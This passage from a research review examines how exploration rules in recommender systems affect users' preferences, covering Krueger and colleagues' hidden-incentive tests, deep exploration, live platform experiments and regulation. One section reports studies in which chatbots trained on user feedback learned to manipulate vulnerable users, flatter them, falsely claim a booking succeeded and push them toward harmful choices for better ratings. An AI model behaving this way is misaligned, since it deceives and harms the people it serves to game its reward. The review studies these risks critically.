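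The random recommender left beliefs almost unchanged, but this is weak evidence that random feeds are safe, because all of its users had gone by step 80. Sparr also assumes that content has no effect on people until they click something, so a feed that gets few clicks cannot have much influence.

### Hiding the incentive from the learner

One obvious safeguard against planning ahead is to train a myopic learner, which maximises only the next reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examined how reliable this is in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the learner wouldn't learn that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. For example, a news site could improve its predictions by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. A myopic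 learner has this incentive, but it stays hidden because the learner doesn't observe how driving readers away affects its predictions. Krueger and colleagues warn that changing the training method could reveal the incentive even if the reward stayed the same.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" describes two simple "unit tests" for whether a learner will change its future data to make its task easier. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, and it is scored by squared error. The best prediction for both is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero next time, which makes it easy to predict. The learner fails the test if it accepts a larger error now for a smaller one later.

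The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more immediately, while cooperating always adds 1 to the next reward. Cooperating therefore gives up some reward now for more later, as changing a user's tastes could. Always cooperating averages a reward of 0, compared with −½ for always defecting, but a myopic learner should still defect because it considers only the immediate reward.

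Ordinary myopic learners passed both tests. They often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common method that runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals between replacements. Each learner remained myopic, but the replacement step selected learners based on rewards that partly depended on their earlier choices.

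This can happen even when replacement follows every round. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0, and then one switches to defecting. It earns ½, so the method replaces another learner with a copy of it. In the next round the copy earns ½, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector falls to −½. A round later both defectors earn −½, and the cooperators, still at 0, start to replace them.

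Population-based training is a form of exploration that tries out whole learners instead of single actions. Krueger and colleagues found that a different method of adjusting learners from the outside also revealed the incentive, but only when it measured reward over more than one round.

Their remedy is context swapping. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so when one cooperates, another gets the benefit. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners. It worked less well with ten learners and replacement after every round, when the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

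### A news site where the remedy failed

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article raises the reader's interest in articles of that type. Readers who are more interested in what they see become more likely to return, much like the self-reinforcing arrivals in Shah and colleagues' model. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article each reader will choose. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, both with and without population-based training.

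With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also moved faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. Readers of a single type typically came to dominate within a few hundred steps.

Some of this extra drift could have been a by-product of better predictions, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, learners with population-based training caused more drift than ordinary ones, but at low accuracy they caused less. This suggests that only fairly capable learners benefit from the incentive, so a designer who tested a weak prototype might see no problem.

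Context swapping didn't reduce drift here, and it made learning harder for the ordinary learners. The method works best when the copies of the environment stay alike. On these sites, each group of readers drifts in its own direction, so a learner's predictions may no longer fit when it moves to a new site. Context swapping is therefore least suitable where users drift.

### How epsilon-greedy exploration made a myopic learner invest

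An ordinary exploration rule can reveal the incentive without a population of learners. Krueger and colleagues gave the prisoner's dilemma test to a single Q-learner with epsilon-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1. With γ = 0, it estimated only the immediate reward of each action, so it should have defected. But it cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of the five runs they highlight. It failed in ten of 30 runs overall, and the failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

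These failures depended on an unusual start. The researchers gave the learner one artificial memory, of defecting after a defection and earning −½, and started the game as if it had just cooperated. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a myopic learner can fail in this way, but not that such failures are common.

This happens because the learner's reward depends partly on its previous action, which it doesn't observe, so it credits the whole reward to its current action. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating. But an epsilon-greedy learner usually repeats itself. Most of its cooperation follows cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and most of its defection follows defection, which gives −½.

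A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. It is an illustration, not a result from the paper. Let p = 1 − ε/2 be the probability that the learner takes the action it currently favours. Suppose it has spent equal time favouring each action, and ignore the moments when it switches. Cooperation then makes up half of all rounds. Whichever action the learner favours, it defects and then cooperates in a share p(1 − p) of rounds, and each of these pays −1. All other cooperation pays 0, so the average reward for cooperating is

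−p(1 − p) / ½ = −2p(1 − p).

Defection makes up the other half. It pays ½ in the share p(1 − p) of rounds in which it follows cooperation, and −½ in the rest, so its average is

[½p(1 − p) − ½(½ − p(1 − p))] / ½ = −2(p − ½)².

| ε | Average for cooperating | Average for defecting | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.095 | −0.405 | Cooperating |
| 0.29 | −0.25 | −0.25 | Neither |
| 0.5 | −0.375 | −0.125 | Defecting |
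| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | Defecting |

At an exploration rate of ε = 0.1, the learner's own data wrongly make cooperating look much better than defecting. When ε is above about 0.29, the learner repeats its actions too rarely for this error to persist.

The same reasoning helps to explain why the start matters. If c is the share of all rounds so far in which the learner has cooperated, cooperating looks better when

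c(1 − c) > 2p(1 − p).

At ε = 0.1, this holds when c is between about 11% and 89%. Outside that range, defecting looks better. Above 89%, the learner defects for a while and c falls back. Below 11%, the learner keeps defecting and c falls towards 5%, the level that random picks maintain. The learner can therefore settle at either 89% or 5% cooperation, depending on its early history.

At 89% cooperation, the calculation gives both actions an estimated reward of about −0.05, close to the estimates of around −0.07 that Krueger and colleagues observed in the failed runs. Context swapping eliminated the failures, because each learner's reward then depended on another learner's previous action instead of its own.

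In this case, more random exploration makes a system less likely to invest in changing its environment. Rules that explore less as evidence builds up, such as epsilon-greedy with a shrinking ε, would repeat actions more often and so might be more prone to the error, but Krueger and colleagues didn't test them.

A feed could make the same mistake. Clicks on its usual kind of post are partly due to earlier posts of that kind, but a myopic system that doesn't track the user's state would credit them all to the latest post. This isn't necessarily harmful. In the clickbait example of Khosravi and colleagues, the mistake would favour solid articles, because a reader who has been getting them is in a better mood and clicks more.

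### Exploration that searches for long-run gains

In the political feed, each polarising post brought enough immediate reward to justify showing it, so a learner could find the policy in small steps. Other gains appear only after a long run of suitable recommendations. Zhu and Van Roy (2021) show in *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* that ordinary exploration rules are very bad at finding these delayed gains.

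The paper's simplest example has one user and two genres. The user gives no feedback until the system has recommended the right genre T times in a row during a visit. Epsilon-greedy explores at random, regardless of what the system still needs to learn. In their usual form, UCB and Thompson sampling direct exploration only toward learning about the immediate reward, which here is zero until the last step.

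| Rule | Visits needed to learn the right genre | With T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | On the order of 2^T | About 1,000 |
| Thompson sampling | On the order of 2^T | About 1,000 |
| UCB | Never learns it | Never learns it |
| Deep exploration | About 2 | About 2 |

Until the first success, each step amounts to a coin toss between the two genres for Thompson sampling, and also for epsilon-greedy if it breaks ties at random. UCB fails because showing a genre shrinks its exploration bonus, so it keeps alternating and never shows either genre T times in a row.

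Deep exploration extends Thompson sampling to whole plans. The system keeps a range of plausible estimates of the long-run reward from each action. When a user arrives, it draws one of these estimates and follows it until the user leaves. In the example, it therefore commits to one genre for the whole visit and has an even chance of choosing the right one.

Zhu and Van Roy ran this example with T = 10 for 100 visits. Two versions of deep exploration satisfied the user in 59% and 71% of visits on average, while epsilon-greedy and three bandit-style rules never did. The differences were smaller in a simulator of shoppers on a large e-commerce platform, where the average reward per visit was 1.1 with epsilon-greedy, 9.4 with the best bandit-style rule and 16.6 with the better version of deep exploration.

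Zhu and Van Roy present this as an improvement, and it would be for a user whose needs take several steps to meet. But the method finds any sequence that increases reward, including one that works by changing the user. With the reader whose interest in cooking grows with every cooking post, the system would learn almost nothing from one random post. If it committed to cooking for 100 rounds, however, it would collect about 30 more clicks than if it showed only astronomy. Chance typically changes such a total by only about five clicks, so the system could detect the gain from a single reader.

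A system that explores better could therefore discover ways to influence users that a cruder explorer would miss, even though both have the same incentive. Zhu and Van Roy didn't measure whether their method changed anyone's preferences, and the tastes in their two-genre example are fixed.

### Language models that learn from their users

A language model produces each reply by random sampling, so the same question can get different answers. Developers use this variety to explore by sampling several replies to a question, scoring them and training the model to write more like the best one. The scores can come from a reward model, a second model that predicts how users would react. In that case, exploration relies on predicted reactions instead of real ones, and users never see the rejected replies. Users do take part when a company tests several versions of the model on the public.

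Repeated sampling can quickly make a rare habit common. Suppose 5% of a model's replies flatter the user and the reward model always ranks flattery highest. The best of four samples will then be flattering about 19% of the time. If training makes this the model's new rate, the next round raises it to 56% and a third to 96%. A habit that the model never produces can't spread this way. Developers limit the effect by penalising departures from the original model and by scoring other qualities.

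In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers trained chatbots by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The chatbots learned to encourage problematic behaviour in users who would reward them for it, while giving suitable advice to others. Some falsely told users that a booking had succeeded, because this earned good feedback in the short term. On political questions, they learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied.

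In the test closest to user tampering, a simulated user faced a decision such as whether to try smoking. The user later acted on the decision, and the result affected their feedback in the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to change its messages to make the harmful action more likely when that action would lead to better feedback, much as the political feed had learned about polarisation. Because the researchers designed the simulated users' responses, the experiment shows what such training can produce, not how often it happens with real people.

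In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training on real users of Meta's AI chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict when a reply would receive a heart emoji, which about one message in 1,000 does. They then trained three versions of the chatbot by choosing the best of four sampled replies, judged on helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. Predicted hearts had no weight in one version, moderate weight in another and high weight in the third. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate-weight version received 9.7% more hearts than the no-weight version, and the high-weight version 28% more. The larger increase is only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

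The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the high-weight version, which sometimes repeated it turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the high-weight one. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a chatbot's influence on a person could matter most. But Han and colleagues measured reactions to messages, so the test doesn't show whether any user's opinions or habits changed.

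A live test also resembles the replacement step in population-based training, because it compares whole versions of a system. If a company kept whichever version had the most users a month later, it would favour versions that had made people more dependent on them, even if nobody had trained them to do so. Han and colleagues chose their signal partly because it was linked to retention. A ten-point rise in the share of first-day replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that a new user would still be active in the second week. They suggest training on retention or trust in future, although they found that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict.

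*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of developing a chatbot in production, reports that its team decided against training directly on predicted user reactions. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where polite flattery is common, so the reward model learned to favour flattery. It also learned to score long answers above clarifying questions, because people tended to wait for the final answer before reacting. The team now uses these predictions only as additional scores for ranking sampled replies. This reduces the pressure towards flattery but doesn't remove it, because the ranking can still favour a flattering reply when the model produces one.

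## What have tests with real people and platforms shown?

Most of the findings so far come from equations or simulated users. Companies have also tested exploration on very large numbers of real people, but mostly to find out whether it keeps them watching, so there is much more field evidence on engagement than on drift.

### Why an ordinary A/B test undervalues exploration

Platforms usually test a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares what they do. These tests often show no benefit from exploration, or even a loss. Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, studied why on a large short-video platform at Google.

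Suppose the platform tries out new videos on 1% of its users. Those users see the videos that turn out to be bad. When a trial finds a good video, the system starts recommending it to everyone, including the comparison group. Both groups gain equally from the discovery, so the test measures the downside of exploration but not its benefit.

The solution is to divide the videos as well as the users. One group of, say, 5% of users sees only its own 5% of the videos, and the comparison group sees a different 5% of the videos. A success in one group then can't spread to the other. In a stricter version, each group's system also learns only from that group's users.

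This design let Bi and colleagues count how many videos got more than a set number of positive reactions. Reserving places in the feed for exploration raised the count greatly. A subtler method, the Neural Linear Bandit, raised two versions of the count by 5.33% and 5.66%. Other live experiments linked having more of these videos available to a better long-term experience for users.

The Neural Linear Bandit adds exploration to an existing neural network. The network turns each pairing of a user and a video into a list of numbers, and a simple linear model uses that list to predict the user's reaction. The linear model also gives the uncertainty of each prediction, so the system can draw a plausible value, as in Thompson sampling. The uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of similar pairings the system has seen, so it is ten times smaller after 400 pairings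 than after four. A new video that resembles familiar ones therefore gets little exploration.

These tests measured engagement and the stock of videos, not drift. A growing stock can slow drift only if the new videos appeal to new interests, and the count doesn't show whether they do.

### Did exploration broaden people's interests?

*Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring drift. It compared ways of exploring in live tests on a Google platform with billions of users. The system picked hundreds of candidates from 10 million items, and a separate program ranked them.

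One method rewarded the system for spreading its recommendations more evenly. Another gave a discovery bonus, quadrupling the reward when a user enjoyed an item on a topic they hadn't interacted with in the past seven days. The two methods produced equally varied recommendations, but users responded to them differently.

| System | Accuracy | Topic variety | Enjoyable surprises | Enjoyment in the live test |
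|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 | Baseline |
| Even spread, stronger setting | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 | Slightly worse |
| Discovery bonus | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 | Significantly better |

The first three measures come from past data. "Enjoyable surprises" counts the recommendations a user liked that came from a topic new to them. Chen and colleagues conclude that introducing people to new things they like improves their experience, and that variety alone doesn't. A bonus for items from new creators, instead of new topics, made no difference to enjoyment.

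The test of the discovery bonus ran for six weeks. Users in the bonus group interacted with more topics each week than the comparison group and spread their attention across them more evenly. Both differences grew over time.

This could be drift towards broader interests, but people may also have chosen more topics because the feed offered more, and the test can't separate the two explanations. The gap could have widened without a change in taste, because the system was also learning which new topics suited each person. If both groups had received the same feed after the sixth week, any remaining difference in what they chose would have been evidence of changed interests.

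More than a third of the interactions counted as discoveries were returns to a topic the user had enjoyed within the past year. About 19% of recorded interactions qualified for the bonus under the seven-day rule, but only 12% would have qualified under a one-year rule.

Chen and colleagues also tested a version that marked each discovery in the user's history so that the system could follow it up. Compared with the bonus alone, this version brought people back on more days and turned more casual users (those active on one to four days in two weeks) into core users. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of better long-term experience. It also changes who uses the system and how much, and people who visit more often are more exposed to whatever influence the feed has.

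### Bandit algorithms with human readers

The closest thing to a test of exploration rules on people is a much smaller study, *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023). Leqi, Zhou and colleagues recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. Each person read 50 comics from five series and rated each one from 1 to 9. The series covered family life, office life, gags, conservative politics and liberal politics. Of the 360 people who finished, 316 passed the attention checks.

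The experiment mainly tested whether preferences stay fixed, as standard bandit theory assumes. Two groups read the same comics in different orders. One group rotated through the five series, while the other read ten comics from one series, then ten from the next, and so on. If preferences were fixed, the average rating of each series should be the same in both groups, apart from chance.

Leqi and colleagues conclude that preferences can change within half an hour. In their study, readers in the rotating group rated liberal political comics 0.57 points higher, conservative ones 0.45 higher and family ones 0.29 higher. Ratings of gag and office comics showed no clear difference.

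The evidence is probably weaker than the published confidence intervals suggest. The intervals are calculated as if one person's ten ratings of a series were independent, but the wide spread in people's total scores shows that some readers rate everything higher. By a rough calculation, allowing for this nearly doubles the uncertainty. The difference for liberal comics would then be about two standard errors from zero, and the other two differences could easily be chance.

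Splitting people by reading habits gave larger differences. People who read comics less than daily preferred the rotating order for every series, by 0.55 to 1.48 points, and for several series this preference is large enough to be convincing even after the same correction. Daily readers preferred the blocks for every series, by 0.39 to 0.69 points, but this is not convincing because there were only 33 of them and a few generous raters in one group could have produced it.

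Even a reliable order effect wouldn't show lasting drift. Temporary boredom could cause such an effect, and so could tiredness, because the block order puts each series at a fixed point in the half hour.

Leqi and colleagues also assigned people at random to one of four bandit algorithms or let them pick each series themselves. They describe this comparison as exploratory.

| What chose the series | People | Average total score (maximum 450) | Said the comics captured their preferences | Would rather choose for themselves |
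|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader | 74 | 319 | 81% | 72% |
| UCB | 40 | 324 | 75% | 50% |
| Thompson sampling | 44 | 312 | 73% | 68% |
| Explore-then-commit | 39 | 324 | 77% | 59% |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | 41 | 308 | 80% | 59% |
| Rotating order | 40 | 317 | 78% | 63% |
| Blocks of ten | 38 | 302 | 63% | 66% |

The four algorithms differ by at most 17 points, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size with about 40 people in each group. Users of the higher-scoring algorithms also weren't more satisfied afterwards. Epsilon-greedy had the lowest total but the highest share of people who felt the comics captured their preferences.

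The algorithms' settings make it hard to compare these results with the simulations. UCB used its usual bonus, which was designed for rewards between 0 and 1, on ratings from 1 to 9. At the fiftieth comic, a series shown ten times has a bonus of about 0.9, which is nearly the whole range for clicks but only a ninth of the range for ratings, so UCB explored far less here. Thompson sampling explored more than usual because it drew a single imagined rating for each series instead of a plausible average. If two series average 7 and 6, and individual ratings vary by about 2 points, the worse series would get the higher draw more than a third of the time, however much the system had learned. UCB explored more than Thompson sampling in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, but probably explored less here.

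The explore-then-commit strategy tried only six comics before showing a single series for the remaining 44. Its readers still gave some of the highest ratings, which suggests that people may tire slowly of a series they like.

This experiment randomised the exploration rule but didn't measure whether the rules changed readers. The final survey asked about satisfaction and memory, but not about how much readers now liked each kind of comic or whether a run of liberal or conservative cartoons had changed their political views.

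### When does novelty stop helping?

*An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that exploratory items often fail to match a user's interests, so more exploration can make a service less satisfying. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) looked for the point where this happens. They call a user saturated when more variety brings no further benefit.

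One study used existing records from 6,040 people who rated films and 1,000 people who listened to music. Four standard recommenders produced lists for them, and the researchers grouped the lists by how many kinds of content they contained. They measured benefit mainly by hit rate, which is how often a list included the item the person chose next.

More variety rarely raised the hit rate for long. In the music data, the hit rate fell steadily as variety increased with one recommender, and rose and then levelled off with another. People with short histories seemed to reach saturation sooner, and Ayiku and colleagues infer that giving everyone the same amount of exploration could be unfair to them.

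None of these people saw the lists, so a hit means a recommender predicted what someone did without seeing its list. A list full of unfamiliar films that the person would have loved counts as a failure. The researchers also didn't vary exploration at random, and a recommender may produce more varied lists for people who are harder to predict.

The finding about short histories could be an effect of the method, which marks a person as saturated at the first increase in variety that fails to raise their hit rate. If variety made no difference and every list had a 5% chance of a hit, about 85% of people with only four lists at each level of variety would appear saturated at the first comparison. With so few lists, the hit rate would usually be zero at both levels, and a tie counts as saturation. For people with 100 lists at each level, the figure would be about 56%.

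Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *UOEP*, found what seems to be the opposite pattern. They trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms on data from a short-video service, adding different amounts of random noise to make them explore. Groups of users with lower click rates tended to do better with more noise. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because a person can have a long history and a low click rate. But neither shows how real newcomers react to more exploration, and neither measured whether anyone's tastes changed.

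### A language model in place of users

Some designers would let each person decide how much to explore. In *Exploration on Demand*, Bianchi (2025) built a film recommender with such a control. It groups films by their descriptions and normally recommends from the groups a user watches most. When the user turns exploration on, up to two thirds of the recommendations come from other groups.

In a test, Bianchi gave the language model DeepSeek-V3 the viewing histories of 300 simulated users. For each user, the model chose between a list with exploration and one without. The table shows how often the model chose the list with exploration.

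| Length of the list | History of 10 films | History of 50 films |
|---|---|---|
| 5 films | 48% | 73% |
| 10 films | 38% | 61% |

Bianchi suggests that exploration becomes more attractive once the system knows a user well. That may be true, but the lists were a poor test of it. For users with 50 films in their history, only 1% to 3% of lists contained any film that the user was known to have rated highly later, compared with 74% to 80% for a standard recommender. The language model was therefore choosing between two lists that both missed nearly everything the user was known to like.

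The paper acknowledges that nobody checked the model's choices against those of real people. The experiment also didn't test the control, because it only switched exploration on and off, and no real or simulated user adjusted it. It measured predicted preferences between lists, which are an even less direct measure of drift than clicks.

### Why logged data can't settle the question

Live tests are expensive and can annoy users, so researchers usually compare bandit algorithms on records of past behaviour. *Exploitation Over Exploration* (Pires, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) examined how well this works by running four versions of a linear recommender on nine datasets. One version was purely greedy, and the others explored using epsilon-greedy, UCB or Thompson sampling.

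The greedy version was the most accurate on five datasets and came first or second on eight. When the researchers used past data to set the amount of exploration, epsilon-greedy and UCB always ended up at the lowest available setting. A company that chose its algorithm this way would hardly explore.

Pires and colleagues conclude that evaluating algorithms on logged data is biased against exploration. A log contains people's reactions only to what they saw or chose at the time, so an algorithm gets no credit for suggesting something they never encountered but would have enjoyed. The experiment also removed items that first appeared in the later data, although exploration can help most with new items.

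But the greedy version may also have suited these data. Slivkins and colleagues showed that greedy choice can succeed when users are diverse and rewards depend linearly on their features, and these recommenders were all linear. The logs aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

Statisticians can partly correct for the reactions missing from a log. One method gives more weight to cases where the old system did what the new one would have done. Another fits a model to the log and uses it to predict the missing reactions, and a third combines the two. Pires and colleagues tried all three, and the greedy version did best with each.

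These corrections are even less useful for studying drift, because drift depends on a long sequence of recommendations. Suppose a two-topic feed picked each post at random, which is the best case for this kind of analysis. To learn how 20 cooking posts in a row affect a reader, an analyst needs readers who got that sequence by chance. About one reader in a million would, and for 50 posts in a row it would be about one in a quadrillion. The analyst can get around this by assuming a rule for how each post changes people, but the study was supposed to discover that rule.

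Logs also don't record changes that happen outside the platform. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) points out that a recommender observes users' choices but not their beliefs. Someone who clicks on an article about a tram line may be persuaded by it, annoyed by it, or only curious about the route.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies reviewed here randomised the exploration rule and then measured people's interests or beliefs outside the system. Such an experiment is possible, and the existing studies include most of its components.

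People would first complete a survey about their interests and opinions, then be randomly assigned a feed: greedy, epsilon-greedy, UCB, Thompson sampling or uniform random choice. All the feeds would draw on the same catalogue and differ only in how they explore. Epsilon-greedy should have at least two settings, one of which explores as much overall as UCB does. Otherwise the experiment couldn't distinguish the effect of the exploration rule from the effect of exploring more.

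A further group would get no feed, to measure how much people's survey answers change without it. People's interests change anyway, and their answers vary from day to day. If each answer has a typical error of 0.3 points, a person who hasn't changed will appear to have moved by about 0.4 points between two surveys. Members of this group would probably spend some of their free time on other platforms, so the comparison would measure the effect of this feed relative to what people do instead.

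Researchers should measure the main outcomes outside the platform. Gomez-Zara, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff on Snapchat*, showed that researchers can link such measures to a company's records. They surveyed 1,073 US users about their interest in familiar and new content and combined the answers with data on what those users did in the app. Their study was observational, but an experiment could use the same method. The experiment could also offer everyone the same menu of articles or videos and record what they pick, so that differences in their choices wouldn't come from differences in what they were offered.

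A six-week test would probably be too short, since the differences in the discovery-bonus test were still growing after six weeks. In Jiang and colleagues' model, raising a click rate from 60% to 88% takes about 350 showings, or 70 days at five posts a day on one topic. Three to six months of exposure seems a reasonable minimum. A second survey some months after the feeds stop would show whether the changes last.

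The experiment should also survey people who quit, since each rule may drive away different people.

The number of people needed for a test depends on how the systems learn. If each person's feed learns only from that person, as in the comics study, about 1,600 people per rule would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two rules.

Most real recommenders pool data from many users, so a chance event early on can affect everyone on the same system. Testing one system per rule would therefore give close to one observation per rule, however many people used it. The experiment would need several copies of each system, separated as Bi and colleagues separated their groups. If just 1% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between copies, each rule would need about 21 copies with 300 users each, or 6,300 people. A platform with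 billions of users could recruit that many people more easily than a university could.

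## Is exploration design a neglected way to limit influence on users?

No one has yet compared how different exploration rules affect real people over the long run. Every learning feed already has such a rule, even if the rule is never to explore, so a designer worried about drift has to decide without that evidence whether to rely on exploration, another safeguard or both.

### The case for exploration and the case against it

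Exploration is easy to change. An engineer can raise the exploration rate ε from 0.05 to 0.1 by editing one number, while most alternatives need a model of how people's tastes respond to what they see. Random posts also help auditors, because the probability of showing each one is known, so analysts can compare people who saw a post by chance with similar people who didn't.

Another advantage is that designers can make a system explore more without first agreeing on what counts as manipulation. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that she will be more satisfied later if it soothes her worries about her health instead, so it does. Alice ends up content, but her earlier self would have been horrified. They also show that the same mathematical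 model can describe both a harmful influence and a welcome one, depending on the story attached to it, so designers can't identify manipulation from the equations alone. They can still spread exposure across topics without deciding whether the earlier or the later Alice is right.

Exploration doesn't control which way people change. Uniform random choice pulls people towards whatever the catalogue mostly contains, and in the earlier models it made some users drift more than a greedy feed did. The amount of exploration a business might tolerate also slows drift very little. UCB and Thompson sampling explore less as they learn, so any protection they give fades as the system settles on a person's favourites.

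Random posts can also do harm. Suppose a platform has 10 million daily users who see 50 posts each, and it picks 5% of those posts at random, or 25 million a day. If one post in 10,000 is seriously harmful and moderators have missed it, random choice alone produces 2,500 harmful showings a day. A greedy system might show such posts to fewer people, but it would show them repeatedly to those who respond. Exploration also reduces clicks, drives some people away and can help a system that plans ahead find posts that change people in profitable ways.

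### Is it really neglected?

Researchers have studied exploration for decades, but mostly for purposes other than limiting influence on users. According to Ayiku and colleagues, designers of bandit and reinforcement-learning recommenders use it to improve long-term learning, reduce uncertainty and avoid settling on an option too early. The Google studies described earlier used it to find good videos and improve people's long-term experience. Jiang and colleagues did recommend random exploration as a remedy for drift in a well-known 2019 paper. Mariano and Frasca cite that paper in 2026 for the danger of combining too little exploration with short-term engagement, although their own model includes no exploration.

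*An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization* proposed a related idea even earlier, in 2018. It traces bias in personalised feeds to the way bandit algorithms converge, eventually showing each kind of user only one group of content. It proposes setting a lower and an upper limit on the probability of showing each group. Unlike ordinary exploration, these limits stay in force however much the system learns. One of the paper's algorithms is a constrained version of epsilon-greedy whose regret grows only with the logarithm of time.

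Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization*, built a news search engine on this principle. It displays an ordinary feed next to a balanced one. By default, liberal articles make up between 20% and 80% of the balanced feed, and the reader can change both limits with a slider. If a new reader clicks only on liberal articles, the ordinary feed can become entirely liberal, while the balanced one stops at 80%. The demonstration shows that such a feed is feasible, but it doesn't measure whether anyone's opinions changed less.

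Regulators have paid exploration less attention. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommenders in plain language, including the most significant criteria and any options for changing the parameters. The law firm Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples of parameters. A platform that picks one post in 20 at random could argue that its exploration rate isn't a main parameter.

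Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Under Articles 34 and 35 they must assess the systemic risks that arise from their design, including their algorithms, and take measures against them. These duties are broad enough to cover exploration. In July 2026 the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, published its second survey of such risks and measures. It drew on risk assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines, as well as on evidence from outside groups. The measures it lists for recommenders include:

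- settings that let people ask for more or less of a type of content
- a way to reset the profile that the system has built
- the option to turn recommendations off and see posts in order of time
- objectives other than engagement or watch time

This list doesn't include exploration, so a platform could stop exploring without changing any of the listed measures. The Board also stresses that it is recording what platforms and outside groups reported, not endorsing it as good practice.

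The idea of using the selection rule as a safeguard isn't new, but regulators don't ask about it and researchers have hardly tested it on people. This neglect would matter more if exploration were the best safeguard available, but four alternatives address influence more directly.

### Penalising changes in taste

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues estimate how a recommender would change people before anyone deploys it, then train it to avoid the changes that look suspicious. The method has four steps:

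1. Train a neural network on past records of what people saw and chose. The network predicts each choice by first estimating the person's current preferences.
2. Use the network to simulate how the same people would change under a new recommender.
3. Value the items that people choose in three ways: by their preferences at the time, by their starting preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.
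4. Train the recommender to maximise the sum of these three values.

Suppose a feed turns someone into a devoted viewer of cooking videos. A cooking video might be worth 0.9 by their current preferences, but only 0.1 by their original preferences and 0.2 by the preferences they would have had after a random feed, for a sum of 1.2. A video worth 0.6 on all three measures would score 1.8, so the recommender would have reason to choose it instead.

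Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated people whose tastes were directions on a circle. Everyone started near 130°, but people chose more predictably near two other points, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving them. The first results assume that the designer knows exactly how these people change:

| Recommender | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed | Sum |
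|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The planning recommender got the most engagement, but its recommendations had no value when judged by people's original tastes. Adding the penalty kept people much closer to those tastes. It also reduced engagement by 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Engagement was only 8% lower than with the ordinary myopic recommender, which many platforms might otherwise use. The rise in the sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommenders trained on the same measure that the sum reports.

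A real designer would have to rely on the network's estimates. When Carroll and colleagues trained and judged recommenders that way, the estimates ranked them in the right order but greatly overrated the worst one. The planning recommender without a penalty had an estimated sum of 7.17, but its true sum was 3.36. The estimate for the penalised one was close, at 15.15 against a true 15.52. A company that approved any system above a fixed score could therefore approve a harmful one.

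This method needs exploration too, because the network has to predict how people would react to feeds they have never had. Carroll and colleagues are hopeful about this only if the records come from many different recommenders. Random recommendations would supply some of that variety. Random recommendations also define the third value in the table, which is a weakness because, in this simulation, a random feed moved people towards the point on the circle opposite the one the trained recommenders favoured.

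### Putting opinions into the objective

Mariano and Frasca treat a recommender the way engineers treat an aircraft or power station when designing its controller. They describe how the system behaves, assign a penalty to each deviation, and calculate the best response. Their objective, described earlier, is safe to use only if the weight on engagement is small enough relative to the penalties, and their examples show what happens when it is too large.

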